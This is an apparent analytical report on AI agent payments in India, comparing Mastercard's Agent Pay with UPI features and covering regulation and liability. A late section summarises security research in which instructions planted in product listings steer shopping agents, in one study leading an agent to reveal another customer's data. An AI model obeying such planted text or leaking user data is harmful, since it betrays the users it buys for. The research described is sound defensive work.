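Industry comments also suggest that a launch is still some way off. Juspay, one of the aggregators in the demonstration, told the Mumbai conference that full autonomy was a few years away. Its head of sales, Ishan Sharma, said agents could already help people find products and check out, but people still had to authenticate and confirm the important steps. He thought India's payment systems and regulations needed to catch up. At a Business Standard conference in October 2026, speakers from Visa, Juspay and Amazon Pay were still discussing the likely first uses of agent payments. Juspay's Pramod Mulani expected travel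 bookings to be among them, because an agent can compare many dates, fares and airlines.

Regulation probably doesn't fully explain why Mastercard has not opened Agent Pay to the public in India. The rules already seem to allow purchases that the user confirms with a passkey, and Mastercard has not launched even those. Banks have to enable passkeys for their cards, merchants have to recognise registered agents, and users need an agent that takes part in the programme. Banks, merchants and agent developers might each reasonably wait for the others. Sharma suggested that shops' own prepaid wallets might suit agents better than payment systems involving many companies, presumably because one company can then set most of the terms.

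Indian cardholders can already have an AI assistant fill an Instamart basket, but they have to pay by whatever method Swiggy offers, without the agentic token and signed instructions that distinguish Agent Pay.

### Availability and use in the United States

The United States is well ahead. Mastercard planned to launch Agent Pay there for the 2025 holiday season and worldwide shortly afterwards, according to FStech's *Citi and US Bank first to try out Mastercard's Agent Pay*. On that schedule, Indian cardholders might have expected access in 2026.

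Availability is a poor measure of how many people use the service. A US cardholder with an eligible card still needs a suitable agent, a merchant that accepts it and a reason to prefer it to an ordinary checkout. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (September 2026) reported that Chiro Aikat, co-president of Mastercard's US business, expected adoption to depend on trust, loyalty, ease of use and control. Mastercard still seemed to be trying to win customers over.

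Mastercard doesn't appear to have published the number or value of Agent Pay purchases in either country. Its one-in-ten figure for autonomous purchases measures how many consumers are willing to make them, not how many do. Purchases that the consumer confirms could attract many more people, and Indian rules already seem to permit them.

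## How AI agents pay through UPI

AI agents in India can already pay through UPI, a bank-to-bank system that far more Indians use than Mastercard. Two of its features suit agents. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments, and Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside for one merchant. NPCI, which runs UPI, designed UPI Circle for family members and Reserve Pay mainly for frequent small purchases. Payment companies such as Razorpay have since connected both features to AI assistants.

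### Delegating payments with UPI Circle

NPCI introduced UPI Circle in August 2024 for people who rely on cash because they don't manage money through their own account. A mother could let her son pay from her account. NPCI's original circular, which TaxGuru reproduces, describes two versions. Under partial delegation, the son starts a payment and his mother completes it with her UPI PIN. Under full delegation, he completes payments alone, within limits. If an AI agent took the son's place, a payment under partial delegation would be a confirmed purchase, and one under full delegation would be a purchase under a mandate.

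NPCI has since tightened the rules for full delegation between people. According to the law firm AMLEGALS, the account holder must declare that the other person is a family member or an employee, and provide details of that person's identity document. An AI agent can't meet either requirement, so agents need separate rules.

NPCI issued such rules on 8 October 2025, in a circular that opened UPI Circle to connected devices, such as smart watches, and to software. Another law firm's summary, Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), treats the circular as the foundation for agent payments on UPI. If Asha, the Instamart customer from the earlier example, linked her shopping agent this way, the process would go roughly like this:

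1. Her UPI app shows the software she is about to link. She approves it with two authentication factors and can set her own spending limits.
2. The bank that connects the agent's app to UPI verifies her mobile number, for instance with an OTP, and records the ID of her user profile.
3. For the first 24 hours, the agent can spend no more than 5,000 rupees in total.
4. After that, it can spend up to 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees a month, at Indian merchants only. It cannot send money to other people.
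5. The bank behind the agent's app checks the recorded ID at each payment, and Asha's own bank checks it again before taking money from her account.

Asha can unlink the agent herself. Otherwise, its permission lapses after six months without use, according to Dubey in *UPI on Internet of Things*. She can link up to five devices or pieces of software. If all five used their full allowances, they would spend a total of 75,000 rupees a month.

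The 1,800-rupee headphones are well within these limits, and nothing in either summary requires the user to name the shop in advance. UPI Circle therefore seems to allow a one-off purchase under a mandate, which is hard to fit within RBI's card rules.

The circular requires the two devices to be close together when the user links them. This suits a watch better than an AI agent, which may run in a distant data centre. Perhaps the phone or laptop on which Asha chats with the agent would count as the agent's device.

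It is also unclear which agents qualify. NPCI must approve each device or piece of software, but Khaitan & Co and Dubey both noted that it had not said which ones it would accept. NPCI planned to limit access to a small group of users at first.

### Setting money aside with Reserve Pay

Reserve Pay works more like a tab at a single shop, except that the customer puts the money aside first. NPCI's *Brand Guideline*, which shows merchants how to present the feature, and Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay*, a guide for software developers, together give the main steps. Suppose Instamart offers Reserve Pay and Asha wants to set aside 2,000 rupees for groceries:

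1. She chooses Reserve Pay in the merchant's app, which passes her to her UPI app.
2. She picks a bank account, a credit card linked to UPI or a pre-approved credit line, and confirms with her UPI PIN.
3. Her bank blocks the 2,000 rupees. The money has not gone to Instamart, but she can't spend it elsewhere.
4. Her agent orders groceries for 640 rupees. Instamart takes exactly that amount from the block without asking for her PIN, and she receives a notification.
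5. The remaining 1,360 rupees stay available to Instamart until she spends them, cancels the arrangement or reaches its end date.

A block can be at most 10,000 rupees and last up to 90 days. The limit of 105.44 dollars that Apetrei reported in September 2026 is almost certainly the 10,000 rupees converted at that month's exchange rate.

The merchant collects the money, so the agent needs no card number, token or PIN. It only has to place an order that the merchant accepts as Asha's. A criminal who took over the agent could have groceries sent to another address, but could not spend the block at a different shop. Asha could lose at most what remains of the 2,000 rupees.

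Reserve Pay allows a customer only one active block per merchant, according to javajack's *NPCI Circulars*, an online summary of NPCI's rules. If Asha shopped at Instamart with both Claude and ChatGPT, the two would apparently draw on the same block, and cancelling it would cut off both. Mastercard's agentic tokens are better in this respect because each agent gets its own.

Reserve Pay also avoids much of the legal difficulty with card mandates. RBI announced the underlying function, which lets a customer block funds once for several debits, in December 2022, so RBI presumably accepts that one PIN entry can cover later debits from the same block. The customer has at least named the merchant and set aside a fixed amount before the agent starts shopping.

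Many UPI users can't use Reserve Pay yet. Razorpay's guide lists four apps that support it: BHIM, INDMoney, Navi and Paytm. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* lists PhonePe and Google Pay, the two most popular UPI apps, as "Coming Soon". Support also varies by bank. Razorpay lists Axis Bank for both savings accounts and credit cards, but lists RBL Bank, Mastercard's other partner in New Delhi, for neither.

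### The ChatGPT pilot of October 2025

Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI announced their pilot on 9 October 2025, the day after NPCI opened UPI Circle to software. Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank were the banking partners, and the online grocer Bigbasket was among the first merchants, according to Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments*. The companies wanted to learn how agents could hold payment credentials and complete purchases on their own while the user stayed in control.

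They demonstrated two kinds of purchase at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. Fintech News Singapore reports that users could buy Bigbasket groceries inside ChatGPT and top up a phone by chatting in the Vi app. Vi was later one of the merchants in Mastercard's demonstration, and Axis Bank and Razorpay took part in both projects, so all three companies are evidently working with more than one payment method.

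Entrackr's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI partner to launch agentic payments in India* describes how a user could ask ChatGPT for a recipe's ingredients, look at what Bigbasket had and confirm the order. The user first had to authorise payments up to a spending limit. Razorpay credits both UPI Circle and Reserve Pay but doesn't make clear which one handled the Bigbasket orders.

The pilot was open only to selected users. Razorpay called it a proof of concept and expected to work towards full production "over the coming months", according to PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*. Onmanorama (2025) reports that Cashfree, a competitor, announced its own agent payment product for merchants on the same day.

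### The Claude pilot of February 2026

Razorpay and NPCI announced their pilot with Claude on 20 February 2026, three days after Mastercard's announcement at the same summit. The pilot covered Zomato, Swiggy and the grocery service Zepto, so Swiggy was a partner in both the card and the UPI projects.

Only a small, closed group of users could take part, though Razorpay (2026) invited others to sign up for early access. Participants used Reserve Pay to approve a spending limit for each merchant. They could then make several purchases without entering a PIN again and withdraw their permission at any time.

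It is less clear what users had to confirm for each order. In one of Razorpay's examples, a user asks for samosas and tea for the office, and Claude checks Zomato and shows the options. The user confirms once in the chat, without a PIN, before Claude places the order.

Razorpay's next example gives the agent more freedom. The user asks for an Italian dinner for two under 1,000 rupees, and Claude chooses the restaurant and dishes on Swiggy, fills the basket and places the order. Razorpay doesn't mention a separate confirmation, though that may only be loose marketing copy. The payment system would not need one, because the user has already entered a PIN for the block. The companies designing the chat would therefore decide whether the user sees the basket first.

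A "yes" typed into a chat window is much weaker evidence of approval than the passkey signature Mastercard uses, and the bank may never see that "yes". But the customer risks less, because the money comes from a small sum blocked for one merchant.

Razorpay describes a pilot with real users and merchants, which is more than the published accounts establish about Mastercard's demonstration. But its announcement doesn't give the number of users or orders, or the failure rate. Most Claude users also don't seem to have access to Reserve Pay. Anthropic's directory page for Zomato tells customers to pay by QR code, which would be unnecessary if everyone could use Reserve Pay in Claude.

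### Pine Labs' P3P

Pine Labs, an Indian payments company, launched a more autonomous service on 11 June 2026. The service's protocol, P3P, extends UPI's existing mandates to payments that an AI agent triggers. After the customer authorises once, the agent can browse, choose, negotiate and pay without further authentication, according to ANI's *Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026).

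The first company to go live was Gullak, which sells digital gold. A customer can tell an agent to buy gold when it reaches a target price. This is like having an agent wait for cheaper headphones, but it avoids most of the difficulties because the customer already knows the seller, one gram of gold is as good as another, and nothing has to be delivered. Gullak is a sensible place to start, but success there would be little evidence that an agent can choose a good pair of headphones.

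### NPCI's Unified Agent Protocol

The pilots show that developers can connect an AI assistant to UPI without a new payment system. What UPI lacks is a common way for banks and merchants to tell whether an agent is legitimate, what its user has allowed it to do, and who is responsible if it goes further. NPCI has been preparing the Unified Agent Protocol to provide this. (Some reports call it the Unified Agentic Protocol.)

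Reuters reported the plan on 1 September 2026, citing three unnamed sources. Its article, published as Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), describes a framework for small payments without approval each time. According to Apetrei's summary of the Reuters report, the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and would probably include:

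- rules that the customer sets in advance for when and how much an agent may pay;
- built-in spending limits;
- identity checks and audit trails, which would let someone reconstruct what the agent did;
- direct connections for merchants;
- a framework for liability, about which the sources gave no details.

One source expected frequent, cheap purchases such as groceries to come first. Later, agents could place orders when a sale begins or buy an investment at a certain price. Reserve Pay's 10,000-rupee cap and 90-day period could also change for agents.

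The protocol resembles parts of Agent Pay. Business Standard reports that agents would be registered, verified and authorised across UPI, while the underlying payment system would stay the same. Mastercard also keeps a registry of certified agents and sends their payments through its existing network. But NPCI runs the system that handles most Indian digital payments, so its registry could become a national standard more easily than Mastercard's.

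NPCI had planned to launch the protocol on 10 September at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. Late on 9 September, the industry learned that the launch would not go ahead, according to five people who spoke to Business Standard. NPCI still needed RBI's clearance. It was expected to spend the next few months working on user protection, governance standards and who might be liable when an agent misbehaves, before seeking clearance again.

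No public evidence shows that the protocol had launched by early December 2026. The launch may only be a few months late, so this doesn't mean RBI has rejected the idea. But the delay weakens the view that NPCI's status as an Indian institution gives UPI an easy regulatory path. RBI seems to want answers to much the same questions whether the agent pays by card or from a bank account.

In the meantime, developers can use the existing features separately. Amazon Pay's Nirav Kamdar told a Business Standard conference in October that the industry shouldn't assume one protocol would dominate. NPCI is working on a second one, the RuPay Agentic Protocol, for its card network.

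### What Visa is doing in India

Visa is working on much the same technology for users and merchants as Mastercard. Its Intelligent Commerce programme supports shopping and payments by AI agents. Its Trusted Agent Protocol, the counterpart of Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework, helps merchants check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do.

Rishi Chhabra, who manages Visa's business in India, presented both at the October conference. According to Business Standard, he wanted agents to stay within limits that consumers set, and companies to be able to trace a transaction from beginning to end. NPCI has similar plans for UPI, so the competing systems differ more in where the money comes from and who runs the network than in their aims.

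According to Apetrei, Visa was still developing agent payments for the Indian market in September. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have a service that Indian cardholders can sign up for. Visa's plan to combine device tokens with passkeys could work under the current rules for purchases that the user confirms, but it would have the same difficulty as Mastercard's when the user is absent.

### Comparing cards with UPI

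The table compares Agent Pay with the two UPI features. The card column describes Mastercard's design, since Indian cardholders can't use Agent Pay yet.

| | Card through Agent Pay | UPI Reserve Pay | UPI Circle for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money sits before purchase | In the bank account (debit card) or unused credit limit | Blocked for one merchant, in a bank account or credit limit | In the bank account, free for other uses |
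| How the user consents | Passkey for each basket, or a signed mandate | UPI PIN once for each block | Two-factor approval once for each agent |
| Limits | Those the user and bank set | 10,000 rupees per merchant, for up to 90 days | 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 a month per agent |
| Merchant discount rate | Up to 0.9% for debit cards at larger merchants; usually higher for credit cards | Zero for bank-account payments under a policy dating from 2020; credit may cost more | Zero for bank-account payments under the same policy |
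| Refunds and disputes | Refund to the card; chargebacks under the network's rules | Refund of a single debit; UPI chargebacks | Online dispute system; UPI chargebacks |
| Reach in India | 55–60 million credit cardholders, plus debit cards; not yet open to the public | Selected apps, banks and merchants | Small group at first |
| Reach abroad | Mastercard is accepted in most countries | Offered in India | Indian merchants only |

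The first argument for UPI is its reach. An NPCI and Boston Consulting Group report counted more than 500 million consumers and 65 million merchants, according to IANS's *UPI reaches 500 million consumers, 65 million merchants, says report* (2025). Mastercard's Gautam Aggarwal mentioned a much lower figure of 350 million users, but both figures are far larger than the number of credit cardholders. Not all of these people can use UPI's agent features today, but they already have a UPI app and a PIN, so an agent service would not have to persuade them to open a new kind of account.

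UPI's other major advantage is its low cost to merchants. RBI's 2022 discussion paper on payment charges describes a zero-charge policy for UPI that the government introduced in January 2020. On Asha's 640-rupee order, a merchant would pay nearly 6 rupees for a debit card payment at the 0.9% cap, and about 13 rupees for a credit card payment if the fee were 2%. Grocery delivery has thin margins, so merchants have good reason to steer agents towards UPI. Aggregators may still charge for their own services. If the government allowed a fee on larger UPI payments, UPI might still keep most of its cost advantage on small grocery orders.

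Card fees can pay for registering agents, monitoring fraud and handling disputes. A free system lacks this obvious source of money, so banks that earn little from a UPI payment may be slower to build these services, even if their customers want them.

The strongest argument for cards is that they can handle larger purchases. A 40,000-rupee flight is far above the current limits of both UPI features, but a cardholder with enough credit could approve it with a passkey. Credit also gives the cardholder time to find a mistake before the bill is due. With Reserve Pay, the customer has to set money aside in advance. Someone who reserved the maximum from a bank account with each of five merchants couldn't use 50,000 rupees of their money for rent.

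The RuPay card network also offers credit. NPCI lets customers reserve part of a RuPay credit card's limit and still earn the card's rewards, an option Mastercard's credit cards don't have. If RuPay credit cards became common among people who use shopping agents, Mastercard would lose part of its advantage to RuPay.

Dispute rights also favour cards, though UPI has chargebacks too. Under card networks' long-standing chargeback rules, the issuer can try to recover a payment when, for instance, goods never arrive. NPCI limits UPI chargebacks to ten for one bank account and five between the same payer and payee, but its *Addendum to OC-184 Modification in UPI chargeback rules and procedures* (2025) exempts fraudulent transactions from these caps. An agent that misreads an order has not necessarily committed fraud, so a customer whose agent kept making mistakes at the same shop might reach the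 lower cap.

With Reserve Pay, a merchant can refund one charge without cancelling the whole arrangement, and can release blocked money it no longer needs, according to Cashfree. PayU's *UPI Reserve Pay* lists a limit of 90 days for the block, compared with 7 days for a hold on a card. The longer limit is useful when a delivery comes in several parts.

Cards have their clearest advantage over UPI in foreign purchases. UPI works with merchants in a few other countries, and NPCI has a subsidiary that promotes UPI and RuPay internationally, according to BCG. But the rules for software under UPI Circle exclude foreign purchases, so an agent booking a hotel in Lisbon would probably need a card.

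UPI puts Mastercard in a difficult position in India, because many of the purchases that seem likely to come first are small and domestic. Most of the merchants in Mastercard's New Delhi demonstration sell things that fall well within UPI's limits, and Swiggy and Vi had reason to work with both systems. Agent Pay may still attract people who prefer their usual credit card, but for groceries it will have to compete with UPI, which costs merchants less and is already familiar to most of their customers.

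## What authentication does not prove, and who pays for mistakes

Mastercard may have registered the agent, the user may have approved the payment with a passkey, and the token may be valid. These checks show that a known user let a known agent pay, but not that the agent bought what the user wanted. An agent that confused wired and wireless headphones, as in the earlier example, could pass all of them.

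When Hindustan Times asked Mastercard's Nitendra Rajput what could go wrong with agents that handle money, he named three risks, and better authentication would not remove any of them. An agent may optimise for the wrong thing, such as speed, against the customer's interests. Errors may cascade, because automated systems amplify mistakes when oversight is weak. Users may also come to rely on the agent so much that they stop questioning its decisions.

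The three risks can combine. For example, an agent might misread a pack size, order far too much rice and repeat the order every Friday, while its user has stopped reading the notifications.

### How well agents choose

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes randomised trials in a mock online shop. Agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored the rest. A product's position on the page also affected their choices, even when they saw only text. Newer models did better on simple tasks with one clearly best product, but a model update could greatly change which products sold.

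This makes Rajput's second risk more serious, because an agent with a million users can make the same bad purchase for many of them.

Several 2026 tests cover newer models. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains 662 shopping tasks built from real Amazon products. The request gave the agent some of the shopper's requirements, but the agent had to look up others in a customer profile or ask about them. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of seven models, succeeded in 57.1% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty came from requirements that the request implied but did not state. Average accuracy was 51.8% when there was at most one such requirement, but 27.2% when there were three or more. Adding requirements that the shopper stated outright had no such effect.

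*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a simulated market. Average scores ranged from 65.9% to 85.6% on 200 buying and selling tasks, and from 56.1% to 91.4% on 60 tasks with a catalogue of 785,022 listings. With the large catalogue, the agents scored 94% on submitting valid actions but 74% on making the right decision.

One of these purchases shows the limits of authentication. Claude Sonnet 5 had instructions to spend no more than 140 dollars, get at least a year's warranty and put quality first. Two products qualified, one at 91 dollars with a quality score of 82 and one at 108 dollars with a score of 96. The agent bought the cheaper one, despite the instruction to put quality first. The market's software correctly accepted the order because the agent had permission to buy and had kept to the budget.

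Other tests had similar results. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), eight models with publicly downloadable weights filled the basket exactly right in only 30% to 57% of trials. One was good at finding the items the shopper wanted but tended to add others. In *CARTBench* (2026), which tests advice on complex and ambiguous shopping requests, none of the ten models passed every required check.

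These figures don't measure how often Agent Pay fails. Researchers make such tasks difficult on purpose, and a phone top-up is much easier than most of them. AI companies have also released stronger models since these tests. But choosing well is evidently a separate problem from paying securely, and the agents tested had not solved it.

### How sellers and assistants influence a purchase

Sellers write the product descriptions that agents read, so they have some influence over what agents buy. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this influence in money. They showed AI models pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one description, such as a claim that 10,000 customers had chosen the product. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time.

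The audit covered 113,472 trials. Six of the additions led agents to choose a product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but their effects were worth anywhere from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. With the strongest of these, an agent might well pay 1,900 rupees for headphones when an otherwise identical pair cost 1,600, and a user with a 2,000-rupee limit would get no warning.

Such a choice can be reasonable, because strong sales are sometimes a sign of quality. But the seller wrote the sentence, and the model had no other evidence that it was true. Several models in the audit, including GPT-4o, are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

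An assistant can influence its user too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which people chose e-books. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the experiments had 2,012 participants, and many more people chose sponsored books when an AI assistant actively promoted them than when the books appeared through ordinary search placement. Participants could also keep their book or take a dollar instead. The persuaded group was not significantly less likely to keep the book, so these people may have been happy with it. Still, a user who confirms a basket may be approving something the agent persuaded them to buy.

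### Security studies of AP2 and similar protocols

Researchers have also tested deliberate attacks on payment agents. Most of this work concerns Google's AP2, whose signed mandates work much like those of Verifiable Intent. The signatures protect an order after signing, but much of the trouble occurs earlier, while the agent is still deciding what to buy.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. With ordinary listings, it behaved as expected. When they planted instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In two of another ten trials, a malicious user got the agent to reveal a different customer's data. The signed mandates stayed valid throughout. The samples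 were small, and the researchers tried only one shopping request.

In a larger follow-up in September, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) got an agent to switch to a more expensive product in 73.3% of trials by adding a single factual claim to a listing. The claim contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore planted commands would not help much. All seventeen Google models they tested were vulnerable to some degree, but one model from another company was swayed only 1.2% of the time, which suggests that developers can train models to resist. Shoppers have no easy way of knowing whether their agent uses such a model.

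Other weaknesses have nothing to do with the AI model, so a better model would not fix them. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) reported 33 of these across three platforms, including 14 in AP2. In the largest group, of 13, software checked who was making a request but not whether that party was allowed to make it. Louck established most of the AP2 flaws by analysing Google's reference code and ran one attack against a working system.

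*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026), a broader analysis, identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built their own test system, where they demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats. The analysis does not cover processing by the card network or the issuer.

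*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) covers AP2, x402, MPP and ACP. The researchers wrote a mathematical model of each protocol and used a program called Tamarin to look for sequences of messages that broke a security rule, such as a requirement that a service be paid for before the provider delivers it. Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 that were already known or served as calibration, and found 40 new inconsistencies. They confirmed ten representative findings with code or other executable tests. In a typical problem, each step looked valid by itself, but what the user authorised, what they paid and what they received no longer matched.

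### What carries over to Agent Pay

None of these studies tested Agent Pay. No independent security test of it appears to be public, although Rajput himself called independent audits essential. Any implications for Mastercard therefore depend on how closely Agent Pay's design resembles the systems the studies tested.

The findings about influence on the agent's choice apply most clearly to Agent Pay. It also relies on an AI model to read listings and pick products, and tokens and passkeys don't improve the model's judgement, so a misleading description would work just as well on an agent that later paid with an agentic token. How often it worked would depend on the model, as the gap between 73.3% and 1.2% shows. Mastercard wants users to be able to choose their own agents, so some users would be more exposed than others.

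The flaws in AP2's code don't directly apply to Agent Pay, because Mastercard runs its own token service. Mastercard may have made similar mistakes, but the AP2 studies aren't evidence that it did. The risk of leaking customer data applies only partly, because an agent in Agent Pay never receives the real card number. A leak should therefore expose less payment data, but the agent may still know the user's address and shopping history.

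The formal analysis is harder to apply. Verifiable Intent links the basket to the payment much as AP2 does, so a weakness in the shared design could also affect Mastercard. But Aviv and colleagues left out the checks that Mastercard and the issuer run on every card payment. Those checks might stop a second payment that reused an old approval, but they would not prevent a purchase of the wrong headphones.

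### The defences and their limits

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Agentic AI Push Spurs Calls for Human Oversight, Clear Rules*, Mastercard has named four guardrails for agent payments: "know your agent", security by design, explicit consumer intent and full traceability. Only explicit consumer intent deals directly with what the user wanted.

The most useful defence is for the user to confirm the final basket, because a person can see that the headphones are wireless. Confirmation works less well against poor value, because the screen shows the 1,900-rupee pair but probably not the identical pair at 1,600. Rajput's third risk also applies, because confirmation depends on the user's attention, and someone who has approved fifty correct grocery orders is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

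Software can do some of the checking. Louck and colleagues designed a defence for AP2 that compares the basket with the listing the agent saw. It blocked altered baskets and requests for other people's payment details, with no false alarms. But when a factual claim had swayed the agent, the basket matched the listing, so the defence could only flag spending that the user had not authorised and ask the user to decide whether to confirm it.

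Spending limits reduce the damage from mistakes, but an agent with a 2,000-rupee limit can still waste 1,900 rupees. Enforcing a limit also requires a reliable total. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of a resort page that shows a nightly rate and mentions a mandatory charge but not tax, so an agent can read the whole page and still not know whether the stay fits the budget. And someone has to set the limits. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present left them empty.

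Signed records are mostly useful after a purchase. Louck and colleagues class Verifiable Intent as evidence for disputes rather than a way to prevent bad purchases. This slightly understates its value for price limits, which companies can enforce, but is fair for requirements about colour or quality.

Fortune (2026) describes a fuller record, in which the AI company would keep the user's original words with the structured limits it derived from them, and the user would approve those limits before the agent started. An investigator could then see whether "wired" had turned into "wireless". This would improve Mastercard's intent records, which the agent writes itself.

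Fraud monitoring is valuable against theft but is the weakest defence against mistakes. Decision Intelligence would probably not flag the wrong headphones bought from a familiar shop. Even a complete record of the outcome may not show an error. Fan and colleagues found that in 99 of the 861 imperfect runs on their 200-task test, the market ended in the same state as in a fully correct run.

### Who bears the loss

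When these defences fail, deciding who pays usually starts with whether the customer authorised the payment. That is harder to tell when an agent acts for the customer.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What the agent makes unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal pays through the user's agent | The bank or merchant, if the user reports it in time and was not negligent | Whether trusting the agent was negligent |
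| The agent buys the wrong item within its limits | The user, unless the shop accepts a return | Whether the AI company owes the user anything |
| The agent exceeds the user's limit | No settled answer | Whether the user authorised the payment at all |
| The shop never delivers | The merchant, after a successful chargeback | Very little, unless the agent gave the wrong address |

These are likely outcomes based on rules written for people. No Indian ruling on a disputed purchase by an AI agent appears to have been published.

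### Unauthorised payments

On 24 June 2026, RBI issued new directions on fraud losses that apply to electronic banking transactions from 1 January 2027. According to Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions*, they replace rules on "unauthorised" transactions with a broader regime for "fraudulent" ones. A payment that an agent made in December 2026 would still come under the older rules.

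RBI issued separate directions for different kinds of bank. Axis Bank and RBL Bank are commercial banks, but summaries of the directions for other kinds of bank give a good idea of the approach, since TaxGuru describes the drafts as similar. Under the directions for small finance banks, customers bear no loss if the bank was negligent or the cause was a breach at a third party, according to RegAlert (2026). The bank must also immediately make a "shadow reversal", a provisional credit while it investigates. Customers of payments banks must report the problem within five days to get the zero-liability protection, according to RegAlert's summary of the directions for those banks.

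If a criminal breaks into an AI company's servers and uses a customer's agent to buy gift cards, this looks like a third-party breach, because neither the bank nor the customer caused it. But the bank might argue that the customer chose the agent and that the bank had no dealings with the AI company. Probe42's *RBI – Responsible Business Conduct – Third Amendment* lists "third-party breach" and "negligence" among the terms defined in the new directions for commercial banks. How banks apply those two definitions to agents will probably matter more than anything else in the directions.

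How the customer set up the agent should also matter. Someone who gave it a PIN or let it read OTPs would have a weak case, because banks have long treated sharing them as negligence. A customer who enrolled the card through Agent Pay and approved payments with a passkey would have a much better one. This is an advantage of Mastercard's design, although it does not prevent bad purchases.

RBI will also compensate some victims of smaller frauds. RegAlert describes a one-time payment of up to 85% of the net loss, for losses of up to 50,000 rupees, with RBI, the customer's bank and the recipient's bank sharing the cost. Business Today's *Lost money in a digital fraud?* (2026) gives a maximum payment of 25,000 rupees. A customer who lost 20,000 rupees could recover up to 17,000, but could not count on the scheme a second time.

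The customer's protection is separate from how the issuing bank and the merchant divide the loss. Under card-network rules, if the issuer authenticated the cardholder, it usually bears the loss from a fraud claim instead of the merchant. That principle would fit well if the customer used a passkey to approve the finished basket, but less well if the passkey approved only a spending limit, a week before the agent chose a shop. In the second case, an issuer would have good reason to object to bearing the loss.

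### Authorised but mistaken payments

RBI's fraud rules offer little help with the wireless headphones, because the user gave the agent permission to pay and nobody committed fraud. Mastercard's dispute process covers goods that are defective or don't match their description, but the shop described these headphones accurately. If the shop refuses a return, the user will probably have to bear the loss or try to recover it from the AI company.

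The outcome is less clear if a seller's description misled the agent. A false claim could give the user grounds for a dispute. RBI's new directions define fraudulent and unauthorised transactions separately, which suggests that a payment can be fraudulent even if the customer authorised it. A true claim that swayed the agent would be much harder to challenge, although Louck and colleagues found that such claims can be very effective.

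Liability is least clear when an agent exceeds its spending limit. David Tilbury of the law firm Pinsent Masons told TechRound that there is "no clear answer at the moment" about who is liable in that case. The user could blame the shop for accepting the order if the shop was directly connected to the agent, but an ordinary web shop may never have seen the limit.

Mastercard has also treated such disputes as an open problem. Sandeep Malhotra, who runs core payments for the company in Asia-Pacific, said early pilots were needed to "explore dispute resolution if there are hallucinations from the agents", according to TechRound. The published accounts of the New Delhi demonstration don't mention a test of a refund or dispute.

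Frontier India's *When Your AI Spends Your Rupees, Who Is Responsible?* describes how everyone involved could decline responsibility. The bank could truthfully say that the payment was within the limit, the payment app that it processed a valid instruction, and the AI company that its agent followed the available information.

Chargebacks can't easily resolve this, because they move money between the issuer and the merchant's side, and the AI company normally belongs to neither. Mastercard could require AI companies to cover the cost of their agents' mistakes as a condition of registration, but it doesn't appear to have announced such a rule. That would arguably be the fairest arrangement, since the AI company is best placed to improve the agent. But it would also make small orders less attractive to AI companies, which might earn a few rupees on a sale and have to refund hundreds.

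Business Standard reported that speakers at the October conference were still calling for clear rules on liability, and NPCI's planned framework for UPI has not appeared. RBI's ombudsman can award up to 3 million rupees for proven losses from poor service, plus 300,000 for harassment, time and expenses (Sen, 2026, *RBI Ombudsman Scheme allows compensation of up to Rs 33 lakh*). This might help a customer whose bank ignored a request to cancel an agent's token, but it would not help a customer whose agent chose poor headphones.

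RBI has since proposed giving customers more control over their digital payments. The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that banks must remain responsible for preventing fraud and compensating victims. The same concern applies to agents, because giving customers more limits to set makes it easier for a bank to blame them for setting those limits too high.

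### Orders that never arrive

A merchant's failure to deliver is the simplest case, because the duty to deliver doesn't depend on who placed the order. The cardholder would normally complain to the merchant first and then ask the issuer for a chargeback. If the claim succeeds, the issuer recovers the money from the acquirer, which recovers it from the merchant, often through the aggregator. RBI's fraud rules would matter mainly if the merchant was fake.

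An agent can still complicate the claim. If it entered an old address, the merchant can show that the parcel went to the address on the order, and the case becomes another dispute about an agent's mistake. The user also needs the order confirmation and any messages about delays, which the shop may have sent only to the agent.

Aviv and colleagues point out that the merchant named in a mandate may be a marketplace, while a different company supplies the goods. A person shopping on the site might notice the seller's name and poor reviews before paying, but a user who saw only the agent's summary might not learn who the seller was until after the order failed to arrive.
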